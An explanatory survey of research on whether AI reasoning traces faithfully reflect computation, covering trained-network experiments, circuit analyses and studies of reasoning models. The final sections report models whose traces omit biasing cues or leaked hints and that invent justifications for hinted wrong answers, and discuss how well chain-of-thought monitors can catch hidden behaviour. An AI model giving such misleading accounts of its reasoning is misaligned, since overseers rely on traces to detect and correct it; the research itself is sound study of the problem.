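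## Experiments with invalid, irrelevant and empty steps

Wang and colleagues' networks wrote a single step, which was either right or wrong. A longer trace can have one wrong line among many correct ones, consist entirely of lines from a different problem, or be just a row of dots. Several groups have trained small transformers on traces like these and found that the models often remained accurate. Some conclude that nobody should read a trace as an account of how a model reached its answer. But the experiments mostly measure accuracy and validity, and what they show about faithfulness depends on whether the network needed its trace to reach the answer.

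### Word problems with a dependency graph

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems. It draws a dependency graph, a set of quantities with an arrow from one to another wherever the second depends on the first. It then describes the graph in English sentences, shuffles them and asks for one of the quantities. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so that networks don't fail just because the numbers are large.

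*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) includes this short problem, which I have reworded slightly to sound more natural. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a section of the intestine). Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

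| Quantity | Calculation modulo 23 |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| Manatees per marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Salivary glands per manatee | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 16 |
| Organs per marsh | 21 × 16 = 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant. No sentence gives the last two quantities, so the solver has to know that ilea and salivary glands are organs. The network learns these categories from many training problems. The reference trace has one sentence for each quantity needed to answer the question, in an order that follows the arrows. Each sentence assigns its quantity a letter, as in "Define Manatee's Ileum as w; so w = 18." A problem's difficulty is its number of operations (five here), counting every given or copied value and every sum or product.

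Because the generator keeps the graph, a program can check any trace a network writes. It verifies that each symbol was defined earlier, that each step uses exactly the inputs specified in the graph, that the arithmetic is right and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. A trace would be invalid if the network computed the organs per manatee by adding the 21 manatees, instead of the 21 salivary glands, to the 18 ilea, even though the result would be the same. But the program doesn't test how a step combines its inputs, so a trace that multiplies the wrong pairs of numbers can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

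### Whether the networks plan

Ye and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. It solved 99% of new problems of the same difficulty. They counted a solution only if its whole trace was correct, and by this standard the network still solved 76.8% of problems with 23 operations. It also almost never computed a quantity that the question didn't need. They take this as evidence that the network plans its solution before it writes the first step.

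They looked for the plan inside the network with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a trained network's vectors. At the end of the question, before the network wrote anything, a probe could predict whether a given quantity was necessary with an accuracy of 99.8% for problems with 15 operations and 94.7% for 23. Other probes could predict which quantities depended on which, even for quantities irrelevant to the question. When the network wrote an unnecessary step, the probe had often classified the quantity in that step as necessary. In one set of problems with 15 operations, this was true of 227 of 332 unnecessary quantities.

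If Ye and colleagues are right, even a valid trace leaves out part of how the network reached its answer, because the reference traces contain only calculations and the network selects what to calculate inside its layers. The manatee solution, for example, would not show that the network had evaluated the walruses and excluded them.

Puduppully and colleagues doubt that the short solutions are evidence of planning. Every training problem asks for the quantity at the end of the graph, on which nothing else depends. A network that simply computed its way to the end would also leave out unnecessary quantities. To separate the two explanations, they kept the text of each problem but asked for a different quantity. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions containing unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. With a larger set of irrelevant sentences, it rose from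 1.3% to 9.6%. Of the unnecessary quantities computed, 89% to 97% lay on the way to the original end of the graph, although these were only 18% to 28% of those available.

So the network has some tendency to work towards the usual endpoint. But if it always did this, most of its traces for the new questions would have contained unnecessary steps, and more than 90% of the correct ones had none. It seems more likely that the network usually selects the steps needed to answer the question, but sometimes includes steps towards the usual endpoint.

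In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained networks on traces that computed every quantity in the problem. At 15 operations, these networks wrote an average of 2.45 unnecessary quantities per trace, out of 2.66 available. This shows that networks copy the style of their training traces. Ye and colleagues could accept this, because a network that has learned to write short solutions still has to work out somewhere which quantities to leave out.

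### Right answers after invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues then asked how often a correct answer comes with an invalid trace. They followed the recipe of Ye and colleagues and trained only on valid, minimal traces. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. They conclude that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems become less like those in training.

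That is true, but it could suggest that the network gradually stops using its trace, and the counts they publish point to a simpler explanation:

| Operations | Traces that are invalid | Right answers after an invalid trace | Right answers after a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1% | 41% | over 99% |
| 20 | 20% | 32% | 96% |
| 21 | 29% | 33% | 96% |
| 22 | 43% | 34% | 94% |
| 23 | 58% | 32% | 94% |

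On problems with 20 or more operations, about a third of invalid traces end in a correct answer, regardless of difficulty. (The 41% in the first row comes from only 49 invalid traces.) The link between trace and answer hardly changes as problems get harder, but the network makes more mistakes, so a larger share of its correct answers follow invalid traces.

The mistakes themselves also look like lucky escapes. Of the 750 invalid traces that accompanied correct answers at 23 operations, 366 had an error that one could find without looking at the problem. Nearly all of these failed to parse, for example because the network wrote a capital U for a quantity it had called u. None contained an arithmetic error. The other 384, or 51%, looked flawless until the checker compared them with the problem. In 377 of these, a step used the wrong input:

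| What happened to the error | Traces |
|---|---|
| The wrong input led to the same value as the right one | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value reached the answer but made no difference | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

Zeros are common in iGSM because any product with a zero factor is 0. About 15% of all answers are 0. In Puduppully and colleagues' first example, the network multiplies a quantity by the cell count of the wrong organ, but the quantity is 0, so the mistake doesn't change the product.

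Traces like this are invalid but may well be faithful. A network that reads every value from its own trace, but occasionally picks the wrong one, would make these errors and sometimes still reach the right answer. A network that computes some values directly from the problem could also produce the same traces. Changing a value in the trace could distinguish the two. Puduppully and colleagues say they did not measure whether the traces were faithful records of the computation.

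Someone who checks a model's work by confirming only that the steps in its trace are consistent with each other would miss half of these errors. The exact percentages depend on the training run. Two runs with the same recipe differed by ten percentage points in accuracy at 23 operations, and the run behind these tables produced a correct answer with a valid trace for 39.7% of problems, about half the rate that Ye and colleagues reported. The share of correct answers with an invalid trace was more stable, at 29% to 32% in three runs.

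### Steps from another problem

Puduppully and colleagues also trained networks on damaged traces, always followed by the correct answer. In the swapped training set, each problem had the trace of an unrelated problem. In the shuffled sets, the generator shuffled the tokens in a share of the sentences at the start of each trace, making that part unreadable, and left the rest unchanged. No trace from any of these networks passed the checker, which was certain to happen because the networks had learned to write traces that the checker had to reject.

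| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

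The paper's abstract highlights that networks trained on swapped traces keep a high accuracy on problems like those in training. Their accuracy was 81.7%, but networks that wrote no trace at all reached 87.6% (last row), so the swapped traces did not help and probably did some harm. The average is high because almost half of the test problems have four operations or fewer, which a 12-layer network can solve without writing anything. At 15 operations, the swapped network's accuracy is close to the 15% it would get by always answering 0.

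Swapping the traces in effect erases them, because during training the trace contained no information about the problem. The network therefore had no reason to read the trace or adapt it to the question. In two printed examples, one about the bones of a shark and the other about lizards, the network wrote nearly the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, then gave the correct answer. These traces are unfaithful, but the problems had only three operations each, and the network could solve such problems directly.

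The row without traces also shows roughly where this network begins to need one. Without a trace, the network's accuracy was 100% for up to four operations, 94% for seven, 58% for ten and 25% for fifteen. As with the permutation tasks, these failures could be due to training as well as depth, so the numbers are only an estimate of the ceiling on what the network can do without a trace. Still, hardly any generator of word problems shows the transition so clearly. An experimenter could use the same network to study faithfulness both on short problems, where the trace is optional, and on long ones, where it is very probably necessary.

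### Scrambled steps that help

The shuffled traces are as invalid as the swapped ones by the checker's standard, but they gave a different result. With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the network's accuracy at 15 operations rose to 74.9%, about three times the 24.7% it reached without a trace.

A likely reason is that most of each trace was still intact. Ordinary steps in the right order followed the unreadable block, and the checker rejected the whole trace because of its beginning. The scrambled part of a 15-operation trace covers about five operations, and networks without a trace solve 98% of problems of that length, so the network could work out the first few values internally and continue step by step from there. With half of the sentences shuffled, the scrambled part covers seven or eight operations, which are harder to do internally, and accuracy fell to 42.9%.

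The block may also contain usable information. In one example, a network wrote a jumbled block of names, letters and numbers, then two normal sentences that used B = 13 and K = 22. Both values were correct, and the quantities were defined somewhere in the block. In a second example, the network took the value 5 from the block instead of 19, which led to a wrong answer. The network seems to read values from the block, though it may have recomputed them from the problem. Changing the 13 to a 14 inside the block would distinguish these two explanations.

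If the network does read the block, it relies on an invalid trace and needs at least part of that trace to reach the answer. Whether the trace is faithful depends on the reader, because the values are accurate but a person can't tell which quantity each one belongs to. This is a milder version of the case where the network writes its two-digit numbers backwards, and it arose simply because the training traces had this form.

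### Search logs from the wrong maze

The idea of swapping traces comes from earlier experiments on mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid in which some cells are walls. The answer is a plan, a sequence of moves from start to goal.

The reference trace is a log of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each cell, it sums the distance from the start and an estimated distance to the goal, which here is the number of horizontal and vertical steps it would take if there were no walls. It explores the cell with the lowest sum, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The log has a line for every cell that A* adds to the list and every cell that it explores. A checker replays the log and rejects it at the first illegal operation.

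The network had the architecture of a small Qwen language model, with about 380 million parameters and random initial weights. It trained on 50,000 mazes without loops, made with Wilson's algorithm. Stechly and colleagues tested it on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators. They trained one version on plans alone, one on correct logs and plans, and one on plans with logs from other mazes:

| Test mazes | No log | Correct logs | Valid logs among correct plans | Swapped logs |
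|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 35.1% | 50.1% | 95.2% | 51.6% |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 35.0% | 49.7% | 96.2% | 51.9% |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 21.8% | 30.8% | 82.1% | 41.7% |
| Drunkard's walk (caves) | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 26.0% |
| Random walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Swapped logs were at least as good as correct ones everywhere, and much better in caves. They also beat training without logs, unlike the swapped traces in iGSM. The 2026 version of the paper reports a far larger gain over training without logs on Wilson mazes, with an accuracy of 10.0% without logs, 79.9% with correct logs and 83.3% with swapped ones. Swapped logs also came out ahead with different initial weights, and a different random assignment of logs to mazes changed little.

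Irrelevant logs can't have given the network any information about the maze it was solving. They may have helped by giving it thousands of extra positions to compute in, or by making training easier, for example because they contain many valid facts about grids and distances. Training a network with dots in place of the log would help distinguish between these explanations.

The task also may not need a log. An iGSM answer is a single number, but a plan is a long series of moves, and the network runs once for each move, so it can do a lot of sequential work while writing its answer even without a log. A larger pretrained model that Stechly and colleagues fine-tuned on plans alone solved 99.7% of Wilson mazes, so the low accuracy of the version without logs may be due more to training than to the task.

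The advantage in caves probably also arises because a network that has learned to write an irrelevant log of the usual length has fewer opportunities to make mistakes. A network that imitates A* must continue its log for as long as the search takes. Stechly and colleagues report that networks often wrote until they reached the 32,000-token limit without producing a solution, and that on unfamiliar mazes the length of a log was almost unrelated to how long A* would have taken. In the 2026 version of the paper, 36% of the responses from the network trained on correct Wilson logs contained malformed log entries, compared with 10% for the network trained on swapped logs.

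In 8% of responses, the correctly trained network wrote a log that followed every rule of A* but then gave a plan that did not match it. These responses are more interesting for faithfulness because the network can't simply have read its plan from the log. Stechly and colleagues describe this as a lack of faithfulness between the log and the plan, which seems fair, although a copying error in a long plan would produce the same mismatch.

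Rewarding correct plans did not reliably make the logs more valid. Stechly and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of correct and swapped logs, then trained them further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that He and colleagues also used. With three quarters of the logs swapped, GRPO raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 60.0% to 91.2% but lowered the share of correct plans with valid logs from 30.3% to 13.2%. With only a quarter swapped, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 82.5% and the share with valid logs rose from 84.9% to 91.9%. This fits the odds calculation for rewards, in which training favours whichever way of answering is right more often. The network with mostly irrelevant logs had presumably become better at finding the path without them.

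### Dots instead of steps

The emptiest trace is a row of identical tokens. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small transformers to write dots before their answers on tasks that the same networks couldn't solve when they answered immediately.

The main task is 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list 3, 8, 4, 9, with addition modulo 10, one of the four possible triples works, because 3 + 8 + 9 = 20, which is 0 modulo 10. A list of 12 numbers has 220 triples. No check depends on the result of another, so the network can spread the checks over the positions of the dots. At each dot, attention retrieves some of the numbers from the question and the layers above add them. At the last position, the network only has to determine whether any check succeeded. A second task uses pairs of numbers, but transforms them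 in a way that the prompt reveals only at its end, so that the network can't do the work while it reads the list.

The same method fails for the card moves, where each line depends on the one above it. A dot looks the same whatever the network has just computed, so it can't carry a result to the next step. Dots therefore can't raise accuracy above the ceiling for tasks such as A5.

The networks did not learn to use dots this way from questions and answers alone. Pfau and colleagues also trained them on sequences with the parallel checks written out. When the steps in these sequences were instead adapted to each problem, as in ordinary reasoning, the networks did no better with dots than the baseline on lists of 12 and 14 numbers. One network scored more than 95% on lists of 10, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it had hardly used them.

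For 3SUM, then, a model may need the trace to solve the task even though the trace's content reveals nothing. An experimenter who wants the need for a trace to imply that information passes through the written tokens has to choose a sequential task.

Large models that never received such training can also gain a little from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 filler tokens raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, from 27.3% to 35.6% on a task that involves adding two facts. DeepSeek V3 improved from 21.1% to 24.1% on the same task, and from 61% to 70% on a task about the positions of letters. The filler made no difference when it came before the question instead of between the question and the answer, as one would expect if the models use the extra positions to work on the question.

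### Whether to read traces as thoughts

In their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) use the maze results to argue that researchers should stop treating traces as thoughts. They say a trace may improve accuracy because it gives the network a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the words mean. They see even less reason to trust the traces of reasoning models, because networks trained only on correct logs still write invalid ones, and developers who use reinforcement learning mostly reward the answer and ignore the steps.

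Stechly and colleagues, who include several of the same people, take a more careful position. They argue that nothing guarantees that traces have a meaning people can read, but they don't rule it out. A trace may contain readable explanations because the training data did, and not because the model performs the computations those explanations describe. They therefore advise against relying on traces to monitor models where safety is critical, and recommend checking the model's solutions independently.

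DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model, became known for writing "aha" in the middle of its traces, as if it had suddenly understood something. Stechly and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model has no internal state in which such a change could take place. They reason that each pass differs from the last only by one more token, but each pass can also use the vectors that the network computed at every earlier position. Using probes, Ye and colleagues could read from such vectors which quantities the network had already calculated and which it could calculate next. A written remark could therefore describe the network's internal state correctly or incorrectly, though nobody has shown that "aha" does so.

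Researchers who defend monitoring rely mainly on the argument from necessity. Puduppully and colleagues cite Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), who found that language models struggle to hide their behaviour from monitors on tasks that require a chain of thought. The iGSM results are consistent with this. Swapping traces reduced accuracy only a little on short problems, which the network could solve anyway, but reduced it to the level of a constant guess on long ones. Puduppully and colleagues accept this reading but add that a necessary trace can still be wrong, so a monitor might be reading an incorrect derivation.

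The experiments with swapped traces are also weaker evidence about reasoning models than Kambhampati and colleagues suggest. In Wang and colleagues' noisy arithmetic task, networks stopped using the written step when it was much less reliable than the question. Swapped traces are the extreme case because their steps are always useless, so a network trained on them should learn to ignore its trace. Developers train reasoning models on traces that are mostly relevant to the problem, and rewarding right answers reinforces using those traces whenever they help.

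Kambhampati and colleagues are right on the narrower point that an increase in accuracy after training on traces is no evidence that the traces are valid or that the model uses them as written, because training on irrelevant logs produced the same increase in the maze experiments. They propose checking solutions instead, but a monitor often looks for the reason behind an action, such as a hidden aim or a cue that the model shouldn't have used, and a correct solution doesn't reveal that reason.

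## Reverse engineering of small models that write their steps

Researchers can change a number in a trace and see whether the network's output changes, but this doesn't show how the network computed the output. To find out which earlier tokens the network used to compute its answer, they have to follow the computation inside it, which is feasible if the network is small.

Each layer of a transformer contains one or more attention heads, each with its own learned rule for choosing which earlier positions to take information from. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Probes show what information a vector contains, but not whether the network uses it. To test whether it does, the experimenter can use activation patching, which involves running the network on one problem, replacing the output of a single head or block with its output on another problem,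 and checking how the prediction changes.

### The iteration head

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, studied tasks in which a network updates a running state once for each input symbol:

$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

For parity, the state starts at 0 and $F$ adds the next bit to it modulo 2. A training sequence contains the bits, an end-of-input marker and then every state in order. The standard network has two layers with one attention head each and was trained on inputs of up to 32 symbols.

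To write the next state, the network needs the last state and the next unused bit. The last state is already in place, because it is the token at the current position. (A survey of research on reasoning mechanisms, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, describes iteration heads as attending to earlier written steps, but in the original circuit attention fetches the input.) The next bit is harder to find, because its position depends on how many states the network has written. The circuit finds it and uses it in four operations:

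1. The first layer's head attends to the end marker and copies its position.
2. The first feed-forward block subtracts the marker's position from the current position and adds 1, which gives the number of the next bit.
3. The second layer's head fetches the bit with that number.
4. The second feed-forward block combines this bit with the last state.

For the input 1 0 1 1, the bits are at positions 1 to 4, and the marker at position 5 also serves as the starting state 0.

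| Current position | Last state | Number of the next bit | Bit fetched | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 (marker) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

The attention patterns of the trained networks matched this description and hardly varied with the bits. When Cabannes and colleagues forced the heads to follow the ideal patterns and blocked all other attention, accuracy stayed perfect. When they removed either head's focus on its target, accuracy fell almost to chance.

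The patterns alone don't quite prove that the network uses its last written state. The first layer also processes the question, so the vector at the third bit might already contain the parity of the first three bits. The second head would then fetch that parity, and the network wouldn't need the written state. Another experiment makes this unlikely. Cabannes and colleagues trained a network to copy bits, then retrained only its second feed-forward block on parity. The network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes over the data. Copying doesn't require the first layer to add up bits, so the retrained block very probably combined the fetched bit with the last written state.

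If so, the trace "1 1 0 1" is a faithful but incomplete record of the calculation, because each step also takes one new bit directly from the question. A network can therefore attend to the question and still write faithful steps, so a test that counts any direct influence of the question as unfaithful would misjudge this network.

### Other circuits that write the same trace

Not every network learned this circuit. The position subtraction is difficult when the vectors are small, and some networks learned to simplify it. Their first layer apparently copied each bit to the position of the next bit, so the second head only had to attend to every other position.

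One-layer transformers also learned to write correct parity traces, although they have no second head to fetch the bit. Cabannes and colleagues conclude that there must be fundamentally different circuits for the task, but they don't describe the one these models use. The models might compute each running parity from the previous state or directly from the input bits, so we don't know whether the traces are faithful.

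Parity allows many solutions because the order of the bits doesn't matter. Cabannes and colleagues therefore also used a task in which the network multiplies the state by the next number and adds 1, modulo 11. Order matters in this task, and the networks learned faster and developed iteration heads more consistently. After 200 passes over data from this task, a network could learn parity in fewer than 300 passes in total, compared with about 1,000 when trained on parity alone. So an experimenter can make a faithful circuit more likely by choosing which task the network learns, and even which task it learns first.

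### Neurons that represent states

With two possible states, it is hard to tell a general rule from a shortcut that happens to work. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) used three groups of 60 elements each (A5, A4×Z5 and Z60), which He and colleagues also used in their experiments. Zhang, Du and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network to write the running product after every element.

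In A5, a last state and a next element can combine in 3,600 ways, 60 of which lead to each new state. Activation patching showed that the feed-forward blocks in the last layers matter most for the prediction. The final block alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. Many of the block's individual units, or neurons, respond mainly to combinations that lead to one state. The network thus has a set of neurons for each state and activates nearly the same set whichever combination led there. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states according to a table of rules.

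They assigned 90% of the neurons in the final block to a state, but the criterion was generous. A neuron's match with a state only had to score 0.2, where a random match scores 0.017 and a perfect one scores 1. About 15.5% of the neurons matched perfectly.

Zhang and colleagues then falsified states in the trace. A false state earlier in the trace hardly affected the next prediction, but when the last state was false, accuracy fell to 0.017. The network therefore used the last written state and ignored the ones before it. The accuracy alone doesn't show whether the network continued correctly from the false state. If it did, its answer would always be marked wrong, because two different states in a group never give the same product when multiplied by the same element. But random guessing would also give an accuracy of about 0.017, or one in 60. The neurons' responses to particular combinations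 make it more likely that the network continued correctly.

### A detour around a false state

In the noisy arithmetic task, networks trained on unreliable steps learned to compute the answer from the question. Zhang and colleagues found that noise can also lead networks to work around unreliable steps in a different way. When they trained a network on traces in which the last state was false, its accuracy after a false state rose from 0.017 to 0.896.

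Suppose the network computes that the next state is 17, and an experimenter replaces the written 17 with 42. The network computed 17 at the position before the replaced token, so the vector there doesn't change. Later positions can still attend to this vector and recover the 17. To test whether the network did this, Zhang and colleagues blocked the last layer's attention to that position. A probe's accuracy for the correct next state fell from above 0.9 to nearly zero. The same block made little difference to a network trained on clean traces.

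This is a third route from the question to the answer, through the positions of the trace but not the written tokens. An experimenter who changed 17 to 42 and saw the same answer might infer that the network had skipped the steps, even though it had computed them in order and used a result that was no longer written in the trace. The trace before the edit could be perfectly faithful.

The detour can't replace a long trace, because each hidden handover uses up part of the network's depth, so the argument from necessity still holds for long problems.

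Zhang and colleagues also trained on traces that left out states at random. Probes could then find the next state and the two after it in the vector at the last position, with later states appearing in later layers. Suppressing the first of these states made the second disappear too, so the network had apparently computed them one layer after another. The four-layer networks that He and colleagues trained never learned to write only every second product, but Zhang and colleagues' deeper network, trained on varied omissions, did learn to skip states. Its traces would therefore leave out states that it had computed internally.

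### A path written forwards and computed backwards

In these networks, the written order at least matches the order of the computation. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) reports a network in which the two orders differ. The network has six layers and 1.2 million weights. It receives the shuffled edges of a 16-node tree, a goal and the root, and writes the path from the root to the goal. It was right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

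Suppose the path is 1 → 4 → 9 → 2. The network works backward from the goal, though someone who reads the path will probably imagine it starting at 1 and choosing a branch at each fork. The first layer stores both ends of each edge at one position. The second layer then finds the edge that leads to 2 and retrieves 9, the third retrieves 4, and the fourth retrieves 1, the current node. The network has now found the whole path and writes 4. For the next node, it starts from the goal again.

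To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head only passes on that node, the replacement should not reduce performance. The network kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five edges, the most that its layers can climb. For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and merges the pieces. If this fails, it uses a heuristic about which neighbouring nodes are dead ends.

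Brinkmann and colleagues don't regard the path as a chain of thought, because the network performs several reasoning steps before it writes each node. The path is still a useful warning about traces for easy problems. Every node in it is correct, but the network found the nodes in the reverse of the order in which it wrote them. Checking the path's validity or the final answer wouldn't reveal this.

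*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that one-layer transformers can learn to find paths in trees, in both directions, by writing intermediate steps. Unlike a deeper network, a one-layer network can't climb several levels of a tree in one pass, so it has to write down where it is.

### Stored values, used and unused

Longer calculations contain many intermediate values, and a network may use only some of them. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model, to write out long multiplication digit by digit. They then changed one number in its trace, deleted everything after it so that no later line still contained the original value, and let the model continue.

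In one example, the model multiplies 8493 by 7. It starts with 3 × 7 = 21, writes down 1 and carries 2. Zhu and colleagues changed the carry to 4. The next digit now comes from 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the changed carry implies. They compare tokens like this carry to variables in a computer program, which store a value until a later instruction uses it.

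The comparison held less well when the model multiplied by 0 or 1. In 7967 × 1000, changing a carry from 0 to 9 changed the next digit accordingly, but the model still gave the correct product for the line. It had apparently copied 7967 instead of assembling the product from the digits it had just written. Shortcuts like this were the most common reason interventions failed.

A few lines of a trace can therefore contain one value that the model uses and others that it writes but does not use. A single faithfulness score for the whole trace would hide this difference. With a generator, an experimenter can measure separately how much the model relies on each kind of step and look for steps that are easy enough to skip.

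Interventions succeeded more often on the second task, finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers while moving only right or down. The trace lists the best possible sum for reaching each cell. The scoring may explain part of the higher success rate. An intervention counts as successful if the result matches a simulation, but many cells don't affect the final answer. In the grid that Zhu and colleagues print, the top-right cell has a best sum of 163, and changing it to any other number from 100 to 199 leaves the answer at 498, so a model that ignored this change would get the same answer as one that used it.

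Zhu and colleagues also removed words such as "carry" and "digit" from the multiplication traces and trained the model on the numbers alone. Accuracy hardly changed. So the model doesn't need the words that label the numbers, and high accuracy is not evidence that those labels are correct.

### A model that checks its attempts

All of these networks learned from supplied traces or paths. Reinforcement learning usually produces more varied text, which makes it hard to compare the same step across many traces. However, it can also make a model's responses increasingly similar, which researchers call mode collapse. Developers normally try to avoid this side effect, but Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) benefited from it in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*.

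They trained Qwen2.5-3B on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The rewards were for correct answers and for the required format. With the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the model tries one combination after another, marks each failure with "(not 28)" and ends with 40 × 14 / 20 = 28 "(this works)". Because it always uses these phrases, a program can find the exact position at which it decides whether an attempt has succeeded. (The traces are not always valid. In this example the model gets −10 for 40 − 14 − 20, which is 6, but neither number is 28.)

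Probes could predict the verdict from the model's vectors just before it, usually with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers. Lee and colleagues then looked for attention heads that compare the result with the target. When the model had found a solution, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the prompt. When the researchers switched these heads off on 300 problems that the model had previously solved, the model almost always failed to recognise its correct solution and kept searching. Switching off three of the heads, all in the same layer, was almost as effective.

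The phrase "(this works)" depends on attention heads that look up the target, so it is more than a habit. The experiment doesn't show how the model uses this verdict, because switching off the heads changes both the written words and the internal signal behind them. One could separate the two by inserting "(not 28)" after a correct attempt and checking whether the model keeps searching.

Lee and colleagues say they found critical components rather than a complete circuit. Other methods of selecting heads produced different small sets that also disabled the check.

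### Longer problems and larger models

A circuit describes a network only on the kinds of input on which someone has tested it. Zhang and colleagues trained one network on lists of up to 20 elements and then gave it slightly longer ones:

| Length of list | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |

The rule for combining a state with an element is the same at every length, but the network increasingly activated the wrong neurons after more steps than it had seen in training. We therefore can't infer how it produces its trace at length 25 from the fact that it follows its trace at length 20.

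Larger models also tend to have more ways of doing the same thing. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, after showing it examples of the CountDown format. Using a lower threshold for attention to the target, they identified 552 of its 1,920 heads, and the subset they selected still contained 351. When they switched off either set, the model usually rejected a correct solution at first but then corrected itself, so some other part of the model could evidently do the check too.

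It is harder to draw conclusions about faithfulness from a circuit in a large model. Cabannes and colleagues could block every attention route outside the circuit in their two-head network and confirm that the network still worked. In a model with thousands of heads, finding a circuit that uses the trace doesn't rule out a second one that works from the question. Pan and colleagues cite a study of Llama-2 that found both kinds operating at once and converging in the later layers.

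## Studies of real reasoning models

Nobody can map the whole circuit of a commercial language model, so studies of real models mostly observe behavior. Experimenters give the model a hint and check whether its chain of thought discloses using it, or they alter the chain of thought to measure how much the answer depends on it.

### Biasing cues and damaged traces

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions with added cues towards particular answers. The questions came from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In one version, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was A. In another, the user suggested an answer. Cues towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the traces gave other reasons for those answers. The researchers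 read 426 traces that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

Lanham and colleagues instead altered the traces. They cut a model's trace off after each sentence and forced an answer, or inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. The trace's effect depended heavily on the task. Writing a trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of the eight multiple-choice tasks, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The three tasks were school-level science questions, which require more recall than calculation, so this pattern is roughly what the argument from necessity predicts. Larger models also tended to rely on their traces less than smaller ones.

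These models wrote a short trace because the prompt asked for one. Developers later began using rewards to train models to write long traces before every answer, and it seemed possible that this would make the traces more honest.

### Hints that change the answer

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one of the options. Some hints were opinions, such as a professor's, and others looked like leaked answers or grading code. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint.

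Some answers change by chance, and the score corrects for this. In an invented example with 1,000 four-option questions, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 20 are split between the other two options. Chance moves should be about equally common for each option, so roughly 10 of the 200 would have happened without the hint. If 48 of the 200 traces mention the hint, the raw rate is 24%. Dividing that by 0.95, the estimated share of the 200 moves that the hint caused, gives about 25%.

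Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often made up justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article on this research in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

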